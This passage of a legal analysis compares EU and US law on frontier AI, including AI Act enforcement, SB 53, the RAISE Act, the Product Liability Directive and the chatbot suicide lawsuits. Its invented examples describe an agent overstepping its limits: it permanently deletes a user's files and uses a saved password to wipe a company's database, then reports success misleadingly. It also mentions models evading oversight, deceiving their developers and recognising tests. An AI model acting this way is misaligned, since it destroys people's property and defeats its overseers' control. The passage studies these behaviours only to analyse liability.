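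The Omnibus also changed who supervises many AI products. Under the amended Article 75 of the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office alone enforces the Act against systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model, such as a frontier developer's chatbot or coding agent. The exceptions include AI in products such as toys, systems for critical infrastructure, and certain systems used by police, banks and courts. If a travel company builds a booking assistant on a licensed model, a national authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises the model.

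The AI Office has stronger powers over these systems than over models. It can inspect business premises, seal records, order a company to preserve data and explain its system, and order a withdrawal or recall. It can also impose daily penalties until the company complies. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

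But the AI Act has few obligations for these powers to enforce. An ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system, so the Act's rules for AI systems mainly require it to meet transparency duties and avoid certain banned practices. If the agent repeatedly got around security checks, the AI Office could seal its developer's files but would probably have to base its case on the duties that apply to the underlying model.

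A national authority would still enforce the Cyber Resilience Act against the same agent if users installed it. Under the amended AI Act, information the AI Office collects with its new powers may be used only for the purposes of that Act. The two bodies might therefore have to gather much of the same evidence separately.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU. According to the recitals, codes have "limited legal effect" in any case. The Commission can still set common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

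Legislators moved the AI requirements for machinery into a product law, the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements to it that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's requirements for these systems will no longer apply directly to machinery.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

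These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The listed ways include evading the control of its developer or user. The developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

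SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal deployment. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception is reportable even if nobody is hurt, so California may receive reports of dangerous behaviour that the AI Act's harm-based definition would miss.

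New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to follow California's approach more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report any safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

Both state laws rely mainly on disclosure. They let developers choose their own methods and thresholds, as the EU's Code does, and neither has a recall procedure like those in EU law.

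### The rules side by side

| Law | What triggers the duties | Do they apply before release? | Must the company assess misalignment? | Who enforces | Maximum sanction | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (models with systemic risk) | Placing the model on the EU market | Yes, if the model is going on sale. Disputed for internal use. | Yes, as part of loss of control under the Code | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recall on request. | The Commission. Firms that build on the model can complain. |
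| Cyber Resilience Act | Placing a connected product on the EU market | Risk assessment, yes. Internal use, no. | Only as a source of cybersecurity risk | National authorities | 2.5% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recall. | Authorities. Anyone can complain to them. |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Supplying a consumer product in the EU | Risk analysis, yes. Internal use, no. | Only as a risk to health or safety | National authorities | Fines set by each member state. Recall. | Authorities. Consumers can complain to them. |
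| Product Liability Directive | Damage caused by a defective product | No | No duty to assess | National courts | Compensation, with no cap | Injured people |
| SB 53 | Training a model above 10^26 operations | Yes, including internal use by large developers | Yes for large developers, as evasion of control | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | The attorney general |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developing a frontier model as a large developer | Yes | Yes, under the developer's own framework | New York's attorney general and the new office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The attorney general |

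A developer with an annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to 3% of that turnover, or €600 million, for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The maximum under the Cyber Resilience Act is 2.5%, or €500 million. These fines equal about 11 and nine days' turnover, respectively. Both laws also set an alternative maximum of €15 million, but the percentage applies to a company of this size because it gives the higher figure.

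The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for systems built on a provider's own model. The developer takes in about €55 million a day, so it could pay up to €2.7 million for each day of delay. California's $1 million penalty is less than half an hour's turnover, although it applies per violation and a developer can commit several.

The fines a frontier developer could face are not much larger under the EU's AI-specific rules than under general product law. The two differ more in what an authority has to prove. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an authority usually has to show that the product breaches a requirement or creates a significant cybersecurity risk. Under Article 55, the Commission can fine a provider because its assessment of loss of control was inadequate, even if the model has never harmed anyone. This is a considerable advantage when companies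 need to address a risk before it causes a serious accident.

### Weaknesses of the AI-specific rules

Most large Western developers have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta has not, and the company behind Grok signed only the safety and security chapter (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). If a provider has not signed, the AI Office has no agreed standard for judging whether its alternative approach is adequate.

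Even signatories have a lot of discretion, because much of the Code depends on the word "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Two developers could measure the same tendency to evade oversight in their models, draw opposite conclusions about whether to release them, and both claim to follow the Code.

The best defence of this flexibility is that fixed limits would be arbitrary and soon outdated. Bertuzzi, in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, points out that officials have little experience and no scientific consensus on how to prevent large-scale harm. But if a developer sets a lenient threshold, the AI Office has to show that the developer's judgement was unreasonable, even though it knows far less about the model than the developer does.

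The AI Office is also small. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If 15 providers have models with systemic risk, the AI safety team has about two and a half people for each provider. Each provider may release several models a year, and the Omnibus has also made the office responsible for supervising many chatbots and agents. The Commission hopes to make up for some of the staff shortage with a panel of scientists and contracts with specialist firms.

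Outsiders disagree about what so few staff should prioritise. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few most capable developers and should not neglect loss of control just because there has been no visible warning. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights. Any tough decision against an American company may provoke the US government, which has already attacked the EU's fines under other digital laws.

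Another weakness is that the most detailed duties concern models, although agents cause much of the harm. The Code applies to providers of models, "not AI systems". It requires those providers to consider the systems and tools that people can foreseeably combine with a model, but they cannot foresee every combination.

Suppose the travel company gives its booking assistant access to customers' email accounts and a payment tool, and offers it only through a browser. The model's developer may have tested the model with different tools. The AI Act does not require the travel company to assess loss of control, because it provides a system that is not high-risk. The Cyber Resilience Act does not require it to limit the assistant's permissions, because customers only access the assistant remotely. If the assistant starts using passwords from customers' emails to finish their bookings, the travel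 company, which chose the assistant's tools, had no specific duty under either law to test for this.

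## Can a person harmed by a misaligned system recover damages under the EU's new liability directive?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, requires a manufacturer to pay for the damage its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful and no law required it to test the product. If the travel company's assistant permanently deleted a customer's holiday photographs while searching her email for a password, she could claim from the travel company and perhaps from the model's developer. She could not claim under the directive if the assistant booked the wrong flights, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

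The directive also avoids the Cyber Resilience Act's difficulty over attackers. If a defect and an outsider's act together cause damage, the outsider's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. When a defective agent deletes someone's files, the victim has the same kind of claim whether the agent followed an instruction hidden in an email or acted without outside prompting, and doesn't have to find out which happened.

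### When and where the directive applies

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date from "after 9 December". Under the original wording, neither directive would have covered a product released on 9 December, because the 1985 directive covers only products released before that day.

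An AI agent already on sale in early December 2026 is initially covered by the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. But a major upgrade in 2027 should bring it under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one.

Many member states will miss the 9 December deadline for writing the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

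Germany passed its law implementing the directive in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee has backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, three weeks after the directive's deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

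These delays matter to victims because a person normally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. In a country that is late in transposing the directive, a victim must rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible, or try to recover her loss from the state.

### Which losses count?

Suppose a freelance translator in Munich installs a desktop agent in May 2027, three months after its developer released it. Her home computer's disk is full, so she asks the agent to free enough space for a system update. Deleting temporary files does not free enough, so the agent permanently deletes her family's photographs and her clients' files. It also deletes her synchronised copy of a client company's customer database. When the synchronisation software restores the copy, the agent uses a saved password to delete the original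 from the company's server. It also ruins the firmware of an external drive, then reports that the update can go ahead. No one attacked the agent, and its developer cannot explain why it did this.

The sums below are invented.

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist recovery of the family photographs | €900 | Yes, as private data |
| External drive, used for family and work | €400 | Yes, because its use was not exclusively professional |
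| Photographs that no specialist can recover | No market price | Only if national law compensates non-material loss of this kind |
| Recovery of a spreadsheet with household and business accounts | €300 | No, because the data had some professional use |
| Recovery of client files | €2,500 | No, as professional data |
| The translator's lost income | €6,000 | No, if it results from losing the client files |
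| Rebuilding the company's database | €40,000 | No, because a company cannot claim and the data were professional |
| The company's lost sales | €75,000 | No, for the same reasons |

The total loss is €125,100, and the directive covers €1,300 of it, or about 1%.

The directive treats the drive and the spreadsheet differently, even though the translator used both at home and at work. It excludes property only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes. For data, Recital 22 excludes anything with a professional use, "even if not exclusively so", to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. Many people keep private and work files in the same folders, so this rule will exclude many ordinary losses.

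The translator could recover more only by showing that she lost the €6,000 in income because of the broken drive rather than the missing files. The directive covers all material losses that result from covered damage, and the damage to the drive is covered. But her claim would be hard to argue because she could replace the drive in a day. It would be easier if the agent had ruined an expensive computer.

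A good backup would have reduced her claim, because a victim who can restore the data at no cost may have no material loss to compensate. German law generally does not compensate for the sentimental value of lost possessions, so she would probably get nothing for the photographs she cannot restore.

The directive sets no minimum for a claim. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, confirms that the directive covers property damage "of any amount", and Januschewsky notes that Austria's €500 deductible will disappear. Under the old rules, the €400 drive would have been too cheap to claim for. There is also no upper limit, because the recitals rule out national ceilings on liability.

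Much of the harm a misaligned agent can do falls outside the directive. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as when an agent empties a savings account, or breaches of privacy that destroy no data, such as when an agent publishes private letters. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, and notes that the directive makes sellers of agents liable for harm to people but not for lost money. A victim may have a claim under contract or data-protection law, but could not use the directive's rules that make claims easier to prove.

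The directive covers psychological harm if it is medically recognised, so a user led into a delusion by a chatbot could claim for the resulting illness. The developer might argue that the chatbot only supplied information, which the recitals say is not a product. That argument is weaker than it would be for an e-book, because the AI system that generated the words is itself a product.

### Was the agent defective?

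Whether the agent is defective depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, not on what the translator herself expected. Whether it completed its task doesn't matter either, so it could be defective even though it freed the disk space.

Courts must take all the circumstances into account, including the effect of any ability the product has "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. Under Recital 32, the manufacturer of a product designed "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore "remain liable" for harm that behaviour causes. None of the other general product laws comes as close to a rule on misalignment.

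The recital's scope is debatable. A broad reading would make the manufacturer liable for any unexpected harm from an AI system. A narrow reading would only stop a manufacturer from avoiding liability on the ground that the product learned the behaviour later. The narrow reading is safer, because a recital cannot replace the requirement of a defect and the word "remain" suggests that liability already exists on other grounds.

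The recital bases its rule on the public's legitimate expectation that software and its algorithms are designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. The public can expect that even of a model with fixed weights, though its developer might argue that the model does not learn after release and so never "develops" anything. The directive's list of circumstances is also not exhaustive, so the translator does not need the learning factor to win.

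The directive does not specify what a court should compare an agent with. A careful human assistant would not delete a family's photographs to make room for an update, and by that standard the agent is clearly defective. The developer would prefer a comparison over millions of tasks, in which its agent might destroy fewer files than human users do by accident. A statistical comparison makes sense for self-driving cars, where some accidents are unavoidable, but it is less convincing here because the agent could have asked before deleting anything permanently.

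That missing safeguard may be the easiest defect to prove. The translator can argue that an agent with access to private files should not be able to delete them permanently without the user's approval, whatever the model's tendencies. An authority applying the Cyber Resilience Act would also focus on the safeguards around the model, but the liability directive lets a court treat the model's behaviour itself as the defect.

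A warning in the terms of use that the agent "may delete files" would not protect the developer from liability, because according to Recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If a market surveillance authority had ordered changes to the agent, the court would take the order into account but would not presume a defect from the order alone.

Under Recital 30, a court may find some especially high-risk products, such as life-sustaining medical devices, defective because they belong to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could be powerful for AI because every user of a hosted model version has, in effect, an item from the same series. A desktop assistant is probably not dangerous enough for this rule to apply, but an AI system that controls an insulin pump might be.

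### Who has to pay?

The translator can sue the agent's developer as its manufacturer. If another firm had built the agent on a licensed model, she could sue both that firm and the model's developer, provided the model itself was a defective component. Each could then owe her the full amount, and they would settle their shares between themselves.

This partly solves the problem of companies blaming each other after an accident. The firm that built the agent cannot avoid liability by blaming the model, because it is liable for components it chose to integrate. The model's developer, however, is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product, such as the agent builder's decision to give the agent every saved password.

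When a developer is outside the EU, as many frontier developers are, the directive also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU liable. Software supplied directly over the internet may have no importer. But the AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and a claimant could argue that this representative is liable too. If the translator cannot identify any liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor, such as an app store that sells the agent, to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable.

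The developer cannot exclude this liability in its terms of use. It can argue that the translator was partly to blame, for example because she gave the agent access to the whole disk when a single folder would have been enough. If a court held her one quarter responsible, her damages would fall from €1,300 to €975. If the drive belonged to her husband, her carelessness should not reduce his claim for it, since third parties' acts do not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

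### How to prove a case that nobody can explain

The translator has the burden of proof, but she does not have to prove why the agent deleted her photographs. A record showing that the agent deleted them establishes what happened, and the missing safeguard may be enough to establish the defect. The directive also helps her in several other ways.

The injured person can first ask the court to order disclosure. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. A sensible request would cover the agent's activity records, similar complaints and the developer's tests for destructive actions. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice has to assess its model's propensities in writing, which could help her case. The court could also order the developer to compile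 the evidence into a form she can understand. It is much less likely to order disclosure of the weights, because they are a trade secret and would not tell her much.

Disclosure is a significant change in countries whose courts have traditionally ordered little of it. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes beyond the country's existing rules. But the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. If the translator sues only a small firm that licensed the model, that firm may not have the test results she needs, so she would do better to sue the model's developer as well. The developer can also ask her for evidence, including the permissions she granted and the instructions she typed.

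The court must then presume that the agent was defective in any of three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
- The agent breaches a mandatory safety requirement that is meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The second situation will be more useful to victims from December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start. The translator could then cite the requirement to protect data against changes the user has not authorised. The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk are less likely to help, because they concern EU-wide harm rather than damage to one family's photographs.

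The directive's recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. The developer would reply that its agent did not malfunction, since it was asked to free disk space and did so. Misalignment makes this reply hard to dismiss, because every part of a misaligned system may work as designed. But the directive refers to a malfunction of the *product*, and an update that deletes a family's photographs looks like one to most people. An obvious malfunction would be much harder to argue if the agent had caused the damage through a long series of individually reasonable steps.

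If none of these presumptions applies, Article 10(4) still requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if the translator faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that they are likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology. Under the recitals, a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". That change may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

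The translator still has to show that a defect is likely. Similar complaints from other users would help, as would a demonstration on a test computer, although the agent might behave differently the second time. Causation is easier to prove. Once she has established that the agent deletes files without permission, the court must presume that this defect caused her loss, because missing files are its typical result.

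The developer may rebut all of these presumptions, but will find that difficult if it cannot explain its own model. It might produce thousands of tests in which the agent deleted nothing important, and the translator could answer that the agent may have recognised the tests. The opacity of AI systems, usually a problem for the victim, therefore also hinders the developer here, making it less one-sided than in an ordinary negligence case.

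Cost may be a bigger obstacle than proof. An expert report on an AI agent could easily cost more than €1,300. The directive allows someone to bring a claim on behalf of several injured people, which makes more sense if the same version of the agent has deleted many families' photographs.

### Updates and the manufacturer's control

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product's release. This defence is largely unavailable for software, because it does not apply if the defect is due to software, an update, a related digital service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control.

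The developer of a hosted model therefore remains responsible for almost any change in the model's behaviour. It cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent was harmless in February and began to delete files only after a model upgrade in April, or after three months of learning from users. The developer is responsible for such drift even if it can't be traced, which Nannini and colleagues worry may happen.

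A developer takes a risk if it fixes a dangerous tendency in its newest model but not in an older one. A victim who proves that the older model is unsafe can use the missing update to defeat the defence that the danger appeared only after release. However, the directive does not require anyone to supply updates, and a product does not become defective just because a better version exists.

The directive is harder to apply to downloadable weights, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The recitals relieve a manufacturer of liability for a missing update that it supplied but the owner did not install. A firm that substantially modifies the weights outside the developer's control and then supplies them to others becomes liable as a manufacturer.

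The translator has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. If the failure is unexplained, the parties may dispute when she should have known of the defect. Her right to compensation ends ten years after the product's release, or 25 years for personal injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

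### Does it help the developer that misalignment is unsolved?

The most important defence for frontier AI is that a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the particular company knew, so a developer that never looked for a defect cannot use this defence if existing methods would have found it.

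On its plain wording, the defence is available only if nobody could have discovered the defect, so it fails when a problem is known but unsolved. Developers have known for years that models sometimes pursue a goal by means nobody approved, and signatories of the EU's code of practice have agreed to test for this behaviour.

The developer's best reply is that it knew of misalignment only in general, and that no one could have predicted this model would delete a family's photographs to make room for an update. Courts have rejected similar arguments under the 1985 directive, whose defence has nearly the same wording. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice denied the defence to a company whose mineral-water bottle had exploded from a hairline crack, because the danger was known even if the company could not detect it in every bottle. In 2001 the English High Court reached a similar result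 for patients infected with hepatitis C through blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but no test could identify the infected bags when many of the patients received them.

These cases are an imperfect match, because a cracked bottle differs from the rest of its batch, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights. An undiscovered tendency in a model may be more like a new drug's unknown side effect, which is the classic case for the defence. Whether the defence succeeds probably depends on how new the behaviour is. Destructive shortcuts by agents are a known type of behaviour, so the translator should win this point. A developer might succeed if its model harmed someone in a way that no researcher had described.

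A developer has a stronger defence if its model recognises tests. If every available test would have shown good behaviour, the developer can say that the specific defect was undiscoverable. But researchers know that models can recognise tests, so a court could treat this as another known danger that the developer accepted. Under Recital 52, the defence depends on the state of knowledge while the product was in the manufacturer's control, and a developer controls a hosted agent for as long as it runs it. If other users' records showed the behaviour in March, the defence should fail for damage in May. Article 11 is less clear, because it mentions the time of release "or" the period of control, and a developer would argue that this wording lets it choose the earlier time.

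As the public hears more about agents that misbehave, the developer may also find it easier to argue that its agent is not defective, because nobody is entitled to expect a perfectly obedient one. The English court rejected a version of this argument, holding that the public was entitled to expect clean blood even though doctors knew of the risk. Users of AI agents may know more about the risks they face than those patients did, but they are still entitled to more than the industry's current best effort if that is not safe enough.

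The defence also varies by country. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, that Hungary limits it for medicines, and that Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A family in Helsinki would therefore avoid the argument about the state of alignment research that the translator in Munich would face.

Other states can still follow Finland for particular types of product. Any new exclusion must serve the public interest and be proportionate, and the state must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion. A government could use this power to exclude the defence for AI agents with access to critical systems, for example, without waiting for new EU legislation.

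### What would the withdrawn AI Liability Directive have added?

The translator's client lost €115,000 but cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive. It must rely on its contracts or on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

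The proposal would have applied to companies as well as individuals, and to any type of damage that national law compensates. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions they would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's action.

The client would have gained little from this. A desktop assistant is not a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The client would still have had to prove that the developer was at fault, and would have had help proving causation only if the court found this excessively difficult. A job applicant whom an AI recruitment agent rejected because of her ethnicity would have gained much more, since recruitment tools are high-risk and the Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination.

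Neither directive was designed for harm during a developer's tests. Under the Product Liability Directive, a developer can avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability act that covers testing and development. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists called the withdrawal of the earlier proposal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

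The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute counts the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. Kokalari's answer also leaves out the victims. The AI Act may prevent some accidents, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation.

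## How has product law been applied to AI outside the EU?

The EU's new liability directive classes software as a product. No US federal law does, so judges are deciding the question case by case, mostly in lawsuits about chatbots and suicide. Product liability in the United States is mainly state law developed by courts. Most states recognise three kinds of defect, in a product's design, manufacture or warnings.

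### How American courts judge a design

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself, rely on this test in their case against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In 1994 California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Most people have a view on whether a chatbot should help a teenager plan his suicide, or whether an agent should delete their photographs without asking, but few could say how closely an agent should follow an ambiguous instruction, so the test may not apply to that kind of failure.

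Under the risk-benefit test, the court asks whether the design's dangers outweigh its advantages. In many states the claimant must propose a "reasonable alternative design" that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. She doesn't have to build it, because an expert can testify that it was feasible. California requires less of claimants, which matters a great deal when nobody can fully explain how a model works. Since a 1978 case about a forklift, a claimant there has only had to show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

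An added safeguard is the easiest alternative to propose for a trained model. As an invented example, suppose a desktop agent has a million users, and each year one in 10,000 loses files worth $5,000 because the agent deletes them without asking. The annual loss is $500,000. Asking for approval before each permanent deletion might take every user 50 seconds a year, or about 13,900 hours in total. At $30 an hour, the delay costs about $417,000, so the safeguard is narrowly worth having. If users approved one in five of the harmful deletions without reading the request, the safeguard would save only $400,000 and would fail the test. A developer would dispute all of these estimates.

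Another possible alternative is an earlier version of the same model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The previous version was a working alternative that the company had already released.

It is much harder for a claimant to propose a different method of training. An expert may believe that other rewards would have made an agent less likely to get around blocked steps, but could prove it only by training a comparable model, at enormous cost, and that model might have new faults. The expert could experiment on a small model instead, but the developer would reply that the results do not carry over to a large one. If no known method reliably prevents the behaviour, the claimant may be able to propose only removing the agent's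 tools or not selling it, and courts rarely accept that a whole type of product should not exist.

A claimant could try to avoid this problem by alleging a manufacturing defect, which George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists alongside design defects in its slides on chatbot claims. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer was careful, and the claimant does not have to show an alternative design. Frontier developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and a misaligned model departs from them almost by definition. The developer would answer that the weights are the design and that every copy matches them. Traditional cases, such as those about cracked bottles, favour the developer. But a developer making this argument would be treating the model's tendencies as something it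 chose, which is awkward if it also says it never intended them.

A failure-to-warn claim requires showing that the manufacturer knew or should have known about a danger, and that a warning would have made a difference. Such a claim suits a specific danger, such as a chatbot's effect on depressed teenagers, better than misalignment in general, because a user who reads that an agent "may take unexpected actions" would not know what to do differently.

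### What did the Garcia ruling decide?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. He had spent months talking with chatbot characters on the Character.AI app. Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that strict liability did not apply because the chatbot was software, not a tangible good, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts.

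Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. American courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia were not a product, after two people who relied on it became critically ill. Conway therefore distinguished between the app and what its characters said. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, she treated the app as a product if the defect came from its design and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. Conway also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

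Her distinction is difficult to apply to a chatbot, because its tendency to flatter is arguably a design feature but appears only in words. It is easier to apply to an agent, because deleting a database or copying a password does not express an idea. A misaligned agent may therefore fit American product law better than the chatbots in the current cases do.

The type of loss that AI agents cause is the obstacle to their victims' claims. American courts generally don't award product liability damages for purely financial harm, and they disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property. This helps explain why the leading cases involve deaths.

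Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death or what a safer design would have been. Lawyers disagree about how much the 2025 ruling settled. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still an open question whether the chatbot was a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says the ruling explicitly rejected the defendants' categorical argument about software.

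The order supports Chambers, since it calls the app a product for the purposes of the design claims. But Conway ruled before seeing any evidence, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories might offer "false hope" to people bringing similar cases.

### Raine and the cases that followed

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to kill himself. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The parties are therefore likely to dispute causation as much as ChatGPT's design, and a court could find ChatGPT defective but still decide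 that it did not cause Adam's death.

In February 2026 a California judge grouped Raine with 11 similar cases. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all 12 until another judge took charge of them. OpenAI had supported the grouping, while Adam's father had opposed it. In their request to group the cases, other families listed features they consider defective, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy" (excessive agreement with the user). They also allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate safety testing, according to the National Law Review.

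Sycophancy is the closest these cases come to misalignment. If a developer wants a helpful chatbot but training on users' approval produces one that flatters them, the model has learned a behaviour that nobody intended. But the families allege that OpenAI chose these features to make people depend on ChatGPT. If so, the model did what its developer wanted, and the fault lies in the company's aims. This dispute matters less under strict liability, because a design can be defective whether or not the developer intended the behaviour. Intention matters more for punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct.

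The San Francisco cases have not yet settled whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible for the deaths, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause a related federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). But the judge was deciding whether the federal case could run alongside the state ones, not whether ChatGPT was a product.

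Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several of the families, announced three more lawsuits in October. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, in Law360, describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed for reducing her medication. Bad medical advice is an ordinary malfunction if it was a failed attempt to help.

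In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The foreseeability argument would also matter in misalignment cases, since a developer will often say that it could not have predicted exactly what its agent did.

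### Bills that would make AI a product

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify them as products and let injured people and state attorneys general sue their developers in federal court. The bill covers defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it could help someone whose AI agent emptied her savings account, while the EU directive would not. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability.

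The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Swenson (2026) writes in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress has so far not regulated AI, but that the Democrats' victory in the November elections may change that.

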